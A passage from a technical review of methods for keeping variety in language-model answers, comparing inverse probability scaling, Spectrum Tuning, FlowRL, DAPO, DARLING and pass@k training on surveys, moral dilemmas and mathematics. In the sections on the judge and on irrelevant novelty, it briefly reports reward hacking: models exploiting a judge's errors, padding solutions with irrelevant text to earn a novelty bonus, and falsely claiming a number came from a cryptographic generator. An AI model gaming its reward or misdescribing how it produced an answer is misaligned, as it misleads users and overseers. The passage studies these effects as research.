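r̃_i = r_i / p_i

The gradient calculation has to treat this p_i as a fixed number. Otherwise the average scaled reward would be Σ p_i (r_i/p_i) = Σ r_i for every policy, leaving nothing to maximise. With p_i fixed, the update to each logit is

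dz_i/dt = p_i ( r_i/p_i − Σ r_k ) = r_i − p_i Σ r_k

This is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so the stationary distribution gives each answer a share proportional to its reward.

For two answers, the log of their ratio changes at a rate of

(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) Σ r_k

In the worked example, the acceptable answers each earn 1 and the unacceptable answer earns 0, so the initial rate is −(0.4 − 0.2) × 2 = −0.4. Under ordinary training it was +0.08. Solving the equations shows the ratio moving towards 1:

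| Time | Common acceptable answer | Less common acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer | Ratio with scaling | Ratio without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 47% | 46% | 7% | 1.01 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 3% | 1.00 | 3.6 |

Sinha and colleagues build this into GRPO by estimating each answer's probability from the group of sampled answers. If three different answers appear four, two and four times in a group of ten, their estimated probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the first two are acceptable and the third is not, the scaled rewards are 2.5, 5 and 0, so each acceptable answer receives a total of 10 across its samples. A minimum value for the estimate, ε, prevents very rare answers from receiving enormous rewards.

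An answer absent from the group still gets no reward. With 16 samples per group, a position with a 1 per cent share is missing from 85 per cent of groups, so the correction does little for positions that have almost disappeared.

Proportionality also makes the target much less sensitive to small errors in scoring. Two essays with rewards of 0.80 and 0.75 would have shares of about 52 and 48 per cent, whereas the ordinary optimum at β = 0.01 makes the first 148 times as likely as the second if both start equally likely. However, weak answers still appear if they earn partial credit. A muddled essay scoring 0.4 would appear half as often as a clear one scoring 0.8. Adding 1 to every score would make the target more even, so the reward's zero point also matters. Reward models trained on pairwise choices have no natural zero and can give negative scores, so a developer would first need to convert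 the scores, for example by replacing each score r with e^r.

### Tests of inverse probability scaling

In one test, an agent moved around a grid and chose where to stop. Four separate regions offered the same high reward, and the target was to stop at each point with probability proportional to its reward. GRPO and FlowRL concentrated on one region, while inverse probability scaling reached all four. Its distribution of stopping points was 0.003 from the target, compared with 0.028 for the other two methods. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

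In the grid world with 35 paths to one goal and seven to the other, scaling kept the agent reaching both goals about equally often, but the agent used only a few of the paths to each. A language model trained this way might likewise balance its recommendations while giving the same few reasons for each.

HypoSpace tests whether language models can find all the answers that fit some evidence. A program has the complete set of valid answers, so researchers can measure what percentage of them a model finds.

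| HypoSpace task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains, averaged over five runs, are large but depend on the settings. On the causal task, the result ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent across the 15 combinations of group size and ε tested, and the table shows the best. Groups of four did little better than GRPO.

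The results also depend on recognising when two answers are the same. Two causal graphs are the same if they have the same arrows, but hardly any two essays match word for word. With exact matching, each essay in a group of 16 would have an estimated probability of 1/16. Every reward would then be multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's standardisation would cancel, making the method equivalent to ordinary GRPO.

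### Spectrum Tuning

When only a reward defines the target distribution, a developer has no samples from it to train on. FlowRL therefore uses reverse KL, which needs samples only from the model. Surveys and other collections of human answers provide samples from a target, so a developer can train on them without a reward.

Sorensen and colleagues train models towards a target distribution in Spectrum Tuning. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including individual people's opinions, poems in a given form and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, then gives several answers from the same source in random order. Some tasks also include an input before each answer, such as a survey question.

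The model learns to predict only the answers. Before the first answer, it has only the description and any input, so it predicts best by matching its probabilities to how often each answer appears in the data. Predicting later answers teaches it to use the earlier ones. For example, after seeing several of one person's opinions, it should adjust its prediction of the next. In a fifth of sequences, the researchers omit the description and do not train on the first answer. They train on the data only once, because repetition could lead the model to memorise particular answers.

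Spectrum Tuning was tested on the same three model families and seven tasks as in the comparison of pretrained and post-trained models, using data sources absent from training. Models trained with it had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the developers' post-trained versions. They did better than the pretrained models in ten of 21 comparisons, about equally well in ten and worse in one.

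The gains on value-laden questions were smaller. On international opinion surveys, divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but barely changed for Qwen. On political questions, divergence changed by no more than 0.004 for any model. Spectrum Tuning avoided the large increase in divergence that followed ordinary post-training, but left the models about as far from people's political views as they were after pretraining.

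Training towards a target distribution made the models much easier to use than pretrained ones. They put over 90 per cent of their probability on valid options, compared with about half for the pretrained models. On the 22 generation tasks, given only a description, the Gemma version trained this way produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about six for the post-trained version.

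Human annotators also judged Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. On one set, Spectrum Tuning gave significantly more distinct usable answers than the alternatives. On the other, taken from Infinity-Chat, the tuned model did no better than a pretrained model shown four example conversations, and it often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words". On general capability tests, the tuned models performed about as well as pretrained ones and generally worse than ordinary assistants. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat response and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers need separate models.

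In an additional test, Spectrum Tuning reached the same average divergence, 0.069, from post-trained models as from pretrained ones, which suggests that narrowing is partly reversible. Training on only the first answer in each sequence did slightly better, at 0.067, so the examples within a sequence matter more for adapting to new information than for matching a population.

### Choosing a target and deciding which answers are the same

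These methods can train a model towards very different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the inequality question with a single letter, and its reference model's answers match the survey results. A judge scores the minimum wage and a basic income at 0.75, education at 0.80 and the tax cut at 0.70. The table shows the resulting targets, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Method | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cut |
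|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL, unscaled rewards, b = 15 | 47% | 36% | 13% | 4% |
| FlowRL, rewards standardised in a large group from the reference model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MARA, τ = 0.70 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| MARA, τ = 0.75, β = 0.01 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 25% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| Spectrum Tuning on the survey's answers | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Choosing one of these targets also means choosing a judge, a threshold or a population. A target based on a survey reproduces any imbalance among the people surveyed, while one based on scores depends on the judge's standards.

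Lochab and colleagues argue for giving all correct solutions to a mathematics problem equal probability. If a change in conditions made some of those solutions unusable, an even spread would leave the most probability on the usable ones in the worst case. Their training method, which penalises uneven shares, raised the chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points on one competition benchmark. A checker defines the correct solutions in mathematics, but people may disagree about which positions on a political question belong in the set, so equal shares may not be a neutral choice there.

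If the answers are essays instead of letters, someone must also decide which ones count as the same. Spectrum Tuning doesn't require this decision during training, because the samples already contain the proportions, but researchers must make it to measure the result. Sorensen and colleagues used exact matching for tasks that a program could check, and a trained classifier for chat prompts.

For inverse probability scaling, the rule changes the target. If four positions earn equal rewards, each gets 25 per cent. Splitting one of them, "education and job training", into two would give each of the five 20 per cent. The combined share for education and training would rise from 25 to 40 per cent, even though the essays and the judge's scores were the same.

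## A direct test on moral dilemmas

Zhu and colleagues tested FlowRL only on mathematics and code. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared FlowRL with four reward-maximising methods on moral dilemmas. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who measured typicality bias.) Zhang, Liu and colleagues expected FlowRL to have an advantage because a dilemma can have several defensible answers, but one of the reward-maximising methods scored highest. They concluded that alignment does not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity.

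### The MoReBench rubrics

The dilemmas come from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to score how a model reasons rather than what it concludes. In 59 per cent of its 1,000 scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it makes the decision itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per scenario, and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria.

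In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition notices that Alex, the team's most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would protect Alex but lose the season's only chance to collect data that might help treat oxygen deprivation. The rubric gives three points for weighing at least two competing values, two for noting that turning back risks grant funding, and three for stating a clear conclusion. It deducts three for claiming that either option is universally correct.

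Chiu and colleagues told experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, and to avoid criteria that belong to only one line of argument. To check that the rubrics did not favour a particular conclusion, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

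In a separate set of 150 scenarios, MoReBench-Theory, the model has to reason within one of five moral frameworks, such as Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism. Zhang and colleagues used this set and the general dilemmas, which they call MoReBench-Public.

### The reward and its judge

Zhang and colleagues turned each rubric into a reward:

r = (weight of positive criteria met / total positive weight) − (weight of negative criteria met / total negative weight)

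Negative weights count by their size, so the reward runs from −1 to 1.

The expedition rubric has 45 points of positive weight but only two negative criteria, each worth three points. Meeting a +3 criterion therefore adds 0.067 to the reward, while a categorical claim subtracts 0.5, as much as missing seven or eight of the most important positive criteria would. MoReBench's own formula divides all points by the same total, so the claim would lower the score by no more than missing a single +3 criterion would. Fewer than one in ten MoReBench criteria are negative, so the new formula probably makes penalties much heavier in many rubrics.

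Using GPT-5 to judge every answer during training would have been too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues collected answers from several models, had GPT-5 mark them against the rubrics, and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to reproduce its marks. The small model's marks matched GPT-5's 87.07 per cent of the time on Public and 69.21 per cent on Theory. GPT-5's marks are also imperfect. When Chiu and colleagues compared them with those of human experts, GPT-5's lowest F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and wrongly awarded criteria, was 77 out of 100.

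Training and evaluation both used the same small judge, according to the abstract of a later version of the study. A high score could therefore mean that a model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened when Lee and colleagues rewarded variety in mathematics.

### Scores for the five methods

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained. The reward-maximising methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, which standardises advantages across a whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. Each cell gives Score@1, the score of a single answer, followed by Avg@8, the average score of eight answers.

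| Training | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.43 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.70 |
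| DAPO | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.76 |

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO but lost to DAPO in all eight comparisons. REINFORCE++ clearly beat FlowRL only on Public with Qwen. It did about as well as FlowRL on Public with Llama and worse on Theory with both models.

The evidence against distribution matching therefore comes mainly from DAPO. FlowRL averages 0.64 across the table, and the four reward-maximising methods together average 0.60. Those four range from 0.52 for PPO to 0.72 for DAPO, so scores differed more among the reward-maximising methods than between DAPO and FlowRL.

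Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, and do not say whether they kept the test dilemmas out of training. The eight comparisons are also not fully independent, because Score@1 and Avg@8 measure the same trained models. DAPO scores higher than FlowRL for both models and both sets of dilemmas, by an average of 0.07. Its advantage with this judge is probably real, but the size is uncertain.

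### What an average score leaves out

Neither Score@1 nor Avg@8 measures variety. If one model gives the same compromise eight times and another gives four different recommendations twice each, they get identical results on both measures as long as every answer scores 0.7. Averaging more answers does not raise any model's expected score, which would explain Zhang and colleagues' observation that FlowRL's supposed diversity did not improve its results over several samples.

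Comparing methods by average reward also favours those designed to maximise it. With perfect training, distribution matching could at most equal reward maximisation on this measure.

Zhu and colleagues had argued that exploring more kinds of solution helps a model find better ones. In this comparison, FlowRL scored higher than PPO and GRPO, but DAPO, which has no distribution-matching objective, scored higher still. We cannot tell from these scores whether different people who asked about the same dilemma would get different views.

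FlowRL also does not represent variety-preserving methods well, since its objective is a form of penalised reward maximisation and its target can be extremely narrow. Zhang and colleagues do not report the settings they used. They seem unlikely to have used the method carelessly, because FlowRL's first author, Xuekai Zhu, also worked on this study. Even so, the results provide little evidence about methods with more even targets, such as inverse probability scaling.

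The Theory scores are even less relevant to variety across answers, because the prompt names a moral framework and a model can do well with one good answer per framework. They are closer to a test of steerable pluralism. Qwen's Score@1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76 with DAPO, which suggests that reward training can improve reasoning from an assigned perspective, although the judge was least reliable here. Dierking and colleagues found that training towards one side of a value question made models harder to steer. The results may differ because the Theory rubrics reward following whichever framework the prompt names.

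### DAPO's protection against entropy loss

Zhang and colleagues treat DAPO as a typical mode-seeking method, but one of its main features is meant to prevent narrowing. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and found that its token entropy fell quickly and its answers to some prompts became nearly identical, which they attributed partly to clipping.

PPO and GRPO can use one batch of sampled answers for several updates. To stop the model from changing too much, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 20 per cent above its value at the time of sampling. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

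DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent but leaves the lower limit at 20 per cent, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster without losing it faster. A token that gained the full allowance from every batch would take 13 batches to rise from 1 to 20 per cent under DAPO's limit, compared with 17 under the usual one. Yu and colleagues report higher entropy and more varied samples with this change. In a separate test on reasoning tasks, *Part I* (2025) also found that entropy fell less with a higher upper limit in models that had already been through alignment training.

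This makes it hard to treat DAPO's win as evidence that protecting diversity is unnecessary. But the higher limit may not be why DAPO won. When Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time, the higher limit raised accuracy on a mathematics competition only from 36 to 38 per cent. The largest gain, from 42 to 50 per cent, came from replacing prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong. DAPO also drops the KL penalty and gives long answers more influence on each update. Zhang and colleagues did not test these changes separately on the dilemmas or measure whether DAPO preserved entropy there. Even if it did, higher token entropy could reflect varied wording rather than varied positions.

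Answer length could also explain some of DAPO's lead. Chiu and colleagues warn that longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics like these because they have more opportunities to meet criteria, so they add a length-corrected score. Zhang and colleagues used a reward without this correction and do not report how long each model's answers were.

### The map of high-reward answers

To explain the scores, Zhang and colleagues compared high-reward answers to moral dilemmas with high-reward solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. They embedded 500 answers per question and mapped them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places texts with similar embeddings close together. In the six cases they show, the mathematics solutions form several clusters, while the answers to moral dilemmas mostly form one. The researchers infer that high-quality moral answers are more alike, which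 would let a mode-seeking method concentrate on the best region.

The map is weak evidence for this. T-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort the size of clusters and the distances between them. Zhang and colleagues give no numerical measure of variety to support the visual impression, and six cases are too few to establish a general difference between morality and mathematics. Embedding distance is also an unreliable measure of differences in approach or position.

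It is also unclear which model wrote the 500 answers, or how high a score they needed. If a reward-trained model wrote them, the map could partly show narrowing caused by training. If the model had no reward training, the map would still show only the high-scoring answers that this model tends to write. It could miss a position that would score as high but that the model almost never takes.

### The fashion blogger

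Zhang and colleagues also publish summaries of six answers to one dilemma, two each from the models trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. In the dilemma, a brand sends a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. The dress is poor, so the blogger must choose between praising it to protect those opportunities and exposing its flaws to keep readers' trust.

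All six answers describe the situation, list the advantages and disadvantages of both options, and reach much the same compromise, which is that the blogger should publish an honest but constructive review and contact the brand privately. The differences are small. One answer from the DAPO model recommends contacting the brand before publishing, and one from the FlowRL model suggests discussing a replacement or return. None recommends simply returning the dress and declining to review it.

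Zhang and colleagues see the case as consistent with their conclusion that these tasks do not need diversity-preserving algorithms. But FlowRL did not produce noticeably different positions in this case. If this is typical, the experiment compared narrow models with each other and cannot show how a model that kept several positions would have performed.

The case has other weaknesses. Few people would openly defend misleading readers for career gain, so agreement on honesty is less surprising here than it would be on the expedition dilemma. The published answers include none from the models before training, and the compromise may have been just as common then, in which case the reward did not create it.

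### How a rubric can create a single mode

Rubrics can make answers more alike even if they do not favour a conclusion. In the expedition rubric, four criteria worth nine points cover reasons to continue: the medical research that would be lost by turning back, the grant funding, the researchers' reputations, and respect for a colleague who wants to continue. Another four, worth ten points, cover the risks of continuing. An essay that gave only the reasons for turning back would lose 0.20 of reward, and one that gave only the reasons for continuing would lose 0.22.

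The highest-scoring essays for either conclusion therefore cover nearly the same considerations. An argument the experts did not anticipate gets no credit unless it meets one of their criteria. This follows from the instruction to reward what most good responses have in common. That may be a sensible way to assess whether a model has thought a dilemma through, but the concentration of high-reward answers is then partly a product of the scoring method and does not show that good moral reasoning has only one form.

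The effect on recommendations is less clear. The penalty for categorical claims favours qualified answers, and the new formula makes that penalty much larger. But the expedition rubric also gives three points for choosing between going on and turning back. In Chiu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, and met 32 per cent of the criteria for helpful outcomes, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5. MoReBench therefore does not reward vague compromise in general. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the rubric for the blogger's case, so we cannot tell whether it favoured the compromise there.

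Some rubrics may favour a particular recommendation. The instructions allowed criteria that specify a definite answer, especially in scenarios where the model itself makes the decision. The test with opposing arguments found no overall bias, but 30 dilemmas could easily be too few to detect an average gap of 0.05, and even a gap that small could have a large effect, especially without a KL penalty. Larger biases in individual dilemmas could also cancel out in the average if some rubrics favour action and others favour restraint. These biases would still narrow the answers, because training responds to the rewards for each dilemma separately.

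Even a perfectly neutral rubric would not guarantee varied answers, because training can make a model stop giving one of two equally rewarded conclusions. The six blogger answers could therefore be similar because of the rubric, the training or tendencies the models had before it.

### The narrower conclusion

The later version of the study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, makes a more limited claim. Its abstract states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment". It recommends that researchers establish the need for diversity-preserving training by examining the "evaluator-induced reward landscape", the pattern of high and low scores that a particular rubric and judge produce.

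This is much closer to what the experiment supports. The abstract still reports that reward-maximising methods match or outperform the distribution-matching one. In the March results, that holds for DAPO and partly for REINFORCE++, but not for PPO or GRPO.

If the evaluator determines how many kinds of answer score well, changing the reward may matter more than changing the algorithm. Yun and Oh, in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training with a set of rewards instead of a single score, so that conflicts between values remain visible. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train for several perspectives in response to one query, which is Overton pluralism rather than variety across samples.

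### An experiment to separate the explanations

Three explanations fit the published results. Good answers to these dilemmas may be alike, the rubric may give high scores to only one kind of good answer, or training may discard answers that the rubric scores equally well.

Researchers could run a first test without training a model. They could take dilemmas on which experts disagree and collect strong essays for each position, including some that rely on unusual reasons. They would score every essay with the existing rubric and have human raters with differing moral views judge its quality without seeing the rubric. They could also try a second rubric that gives credit for developing any relevant argument well, without requiring a fixed list of considerations.

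The researchers would then train copies of one model with each rubric, changing one part of the algorithm at a time. For example, they could run GRPO with and without DAPO's higher clipping limit, then add a method that aims for equal shares among acceptable positions. They would train each version several times. On dilemmas not used in training, they would sample perhaps 64 answers per model, including the untrained one, and label both recommendations and reasons. A separate judge and human raters would assess quality by comparing answers of similar length.

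The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expert essays for different positions | Training with the broader rubric | Training for equal shares with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers are alike | Human raters consistently prefer one kind | Little added variety among good answers | More variety, but lower human ratings |
| The rubric favours one kind | Human raters value several kinds equally, but the rubric does not | More variety with similar human ratings | More variety and similar human ratings, but lower rubric scores |
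| Training discards equal answers | Human raters and the rubric both value several kinds equally | Little added variety under ordinary training | More variety with similar human ratings and rubric scores |

The answer could differ between dilemmas, so the researchers would need to report results for each one as well as an average. For example, nearly everyone might prefer the same advice for the blogger, while equally careful people might still disagree about whether the expedition should turn back.

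## Diversity bonuses and rewards for sets of answers

Most rewards score each answer on its own, so a varied set of answers scores no higher than an equally good but repetitive one. To change this, researchers have tried adding a bonus for answers that differ from the others, and scoring several answers together as a set.

### DARLING

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared divergences.) Their method changes the reward in GRPO as follows:

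1. Sample eight answers to a prompt, and use a trained classifier to sort them into groups with the same meaning.
2. Give each answer a distinctness score, which is the share of the other answers that belong to a different group.
3. Multiply the answer's quality score by its distinctness.

In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its distinctness is 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all the others and score 1.

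Suppose a model answers the inequality question in the survey's proportions, every essay has a quality score of 0.8, and the classifier sorts essays perfectly by recommendation. A minimum-wage essay differs on average from 45 per cent of the others, so its reward is 0.36. A tax-cut essay differs from 90 per cent, so its reward is 0.72. Training would then raise the share of tax-cut essays until the rewards were equal.

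If position i has quality r_i and share p_i, its average reward is r_i(1 − p_i). Without a KL penalty, the shares stop changing when every position has the same average reward. With the judge's earlier scores of 0.75 each for the minimum wage and a basic income, 0.80 for education and 0.70 for the tax cut, the shares settle at about 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent. Small scoring errors therefore distort the shares much less than under ordinary reward maximisation.

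This balance depends on positive quality scores. If good answers scored below zero, as they can with reward models trained on pairwise choices, greater distinctness would lower their rewards. Like inverse probability scaling, the bonus also can't restore a position missing from the sampled answers. If all eight answers mean the same thing, every reward is zero.

### How much the bonus contributed

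Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and used a reward model to score quality. The table shows the model's win rates against fixed reference answers on two benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4o, and the number of distinct answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the table includes versions with and without this step.

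| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING was the only version that kept as much variety as the starting model. Omitting the division accounts for more than half of its gain in quality over standard GRPO on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it on creative writing, so the bonus improved quality less than that comparison suggests. But omitting the division hardly increased variety without the bonus.

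Li and colleagues say that omitting the division improves results because the rewards are noisy and closely spaced, and the division magnifies the small differences between them. On Arena-Hard's more technical prompts, DARLING won 31.1 per cent of comparisons and GRPO 33.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

The bonus also helped a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose count of distinct answers was 2.95 before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING. On competition mathematics, where a checker supplied the quality score, Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy was 23.4 per cent after GRPO and 26.9 per cent after DARLING. The share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4 per cent after GRPO and 61.0 per cent after DARLING.

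None of these tests measured positions on value-laden questions. The measure of variety is also not fully independent of the training, because the classifier in the reward and the one in NoveltyBench were trained on the same human labels. The classifier in the reward matched human judgements on only 78 per cent of held-out pairs, and the two classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

### Irrelevant novelty

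A diversity bonus can reward unwanted differences. Li and colleagues tried replacing the classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to add irrelevant text after its solution, including reflections on how hard the problem was, a list of lessons learned and a rating of its own performance. Some answers switched to another language. Average single-attempt accuracy was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for GRPO.

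Multiplying by quality gives some protection, because a wrong solution earns nothing however unusual it is, but it doesn't stop a model from adding irrelevant material to a correct solution. On chat prompts, the word-based bonus gave win rates close to DARLING's but only 3.59 distinct answers.

A classifier of meaning is harder to exploit, though the published examples suggest that it may have similar weaknesses. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the 70B model originally chose 53 all four times. After DARLING it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of the answers it said the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, which was almost certainly false. When a user asked it to name one shop that sells leather wallets, without explanation, the model originally recommended Amazon every time. After DARLING it named three different brands across four answers, but gave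 a paragraph of reasons with each.

Li and colleagues count the differing reasons as meaningful variety. For a political question, new reasons could add to perspective diversity. But if the classifier treated new information as a new meaning, a model could also earn the bonus by adding a different anecdote to each minimum-wage essay. The earlier mathematics experiment with a judge of approaches showed that a separate judge may detect much less variety than the one used in training.

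*Diversity Quality Optimization*, the method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, measures diversity without sorting answers into groups. It computes the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings. If the matrix has ones on its diagonal, the determinant for two answers with similarity s is 1 − s², which is zero when the embeddings are identical and rises as s falls towards zero. This measure has the same weaknesses as other embedding scores.

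### Diverse Preference Optimization

A developer can also encourage variety through the choice of training pairs. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose a rare good answer and a common bad one instead:

1. Sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the score range in one set and answers near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how much of the range each set covers.
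3. Take the most unusual answer from the top set as preferred and the most typical answer from the bottom set as rejected.
4. Train on the pair with the usual DPO loss.

For example, if essays score between 0.5 and 0.9 and ρ is 25 per cent, the top set contains every essay scoring at least 0.8. An education essay scoring 0.8 can then be the preferred answer even though a minimum-wage essay scored 0.9. When ρ is 0, the method is ordinary best-against-worst DPO.

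"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that a judge model rates it as different. Each definition has its own problems. The first, like MARA's reward adjustment, could favour a long or strangely worded essay over one with an uncommon recommendation.

In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1. They took 10,000 samples and calculated the number of different names, cities and occupations as a percentage of the valid answers.

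| Training | Average variety | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The DPO result shows how much training can reduce variety even when all valid answers have the same reward. The original model had called the person "Astrid" more than a tenth of the time. Using word frequency to measure rarity, Diverse Preference Optimization produced over six times as much variety as DPO.

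The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30 per cent, the method gave 74.6 per cent more unique words than DPO, but its average score from the reward model was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The other model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

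The gain was smaller in complete stories. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each keyword list, the stories from the new lists contained only 15 per cent more unique words than those from DPO's lists. The stories shared much of their wording even though their keywords differed. An essay could likewise start from an unusual premise and still reach the usual recommendation. When Li and colleagues compared methods on general chat prompts, Diverse Preference Optimization gave 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as GRPO, but won fewer comparisons of quality.

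### Pass@k training

Pass@k training rewards a model if at least one of k answers is acceptable. Chen, Qin and colleagues argue in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that this encourages exploration, because the best way to succeed within k attempts is to try different solutions.

If each answer passes with probability p, all k independent answers fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The objective is therefore

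pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters θ gives

∇_θ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇_θ p

The last factor is the ordinary gradient for a single answer. Pass@k multiplies it by k(1 − p)^(k−1), a weight that also appears in *RSPO* (2025). The weight is small when p is high because an acceptable answer changes the result only if the other k − 1 answers fail. With k = 8, the weight is about 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than one millionth at p = 0.9.

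In the simplest version by Chen and colleagues, the developer divides the sampled answers into groups of k and gives every answer in a group the highest reward that any of them earned. A wrong answer can therefore gain credit from a correct one beside it. To reduce this kind of noise, the researchers worked out the average result over every possible group. If N answers include N_wrong wrong ones, the average group reward is

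1 − C(N_wrong, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They then standardise the group rewards as in GRPO. With 16 answers and k = 4, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.61 if four of the 16 are correct and 0.20 if eight are. If 13 or more are correct, every possible group contains a correct answer and there is no training signal. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a similar cut-off for a related estimate of the gradient, whose weight is zero if fewer than k − 1 of the sampled answers are wrong.

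Chen and colleagues report that ordinary training barely improved pass@k on reasoning tasks, while pass@k training improved it steadily without lowering pass@1. After pass@k training followed by further training, a 7B model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles. But *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how average pass@1 can fall while pass@k rises. Pass@k training gives more weight to prompts on which the model usually fails. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, improving its answers to those can make it worse on prompts it already handles well.

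### Pass@k on open-ended questions

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that rewarding the best answer in a set preserves the diversity of a model's output. This is reasonable for difficult mathematics problems, where the model can't reliably predict which approach will work, but it doesn't apply to open-ended questions on which any defensible answer passes.

Suppose a checker accepts a good essay arguing for any of the four inequality policies. A model that writes a good minimum-wage essay 90 per cent of the time will almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts. Adding good education essays would bring almost no extra reward, and the gradient's weight is close to zero. Once minimum-wage essays pass reliably, pass@k therefore does almost nothing to prevent training on other prompts from making education essays less likely.

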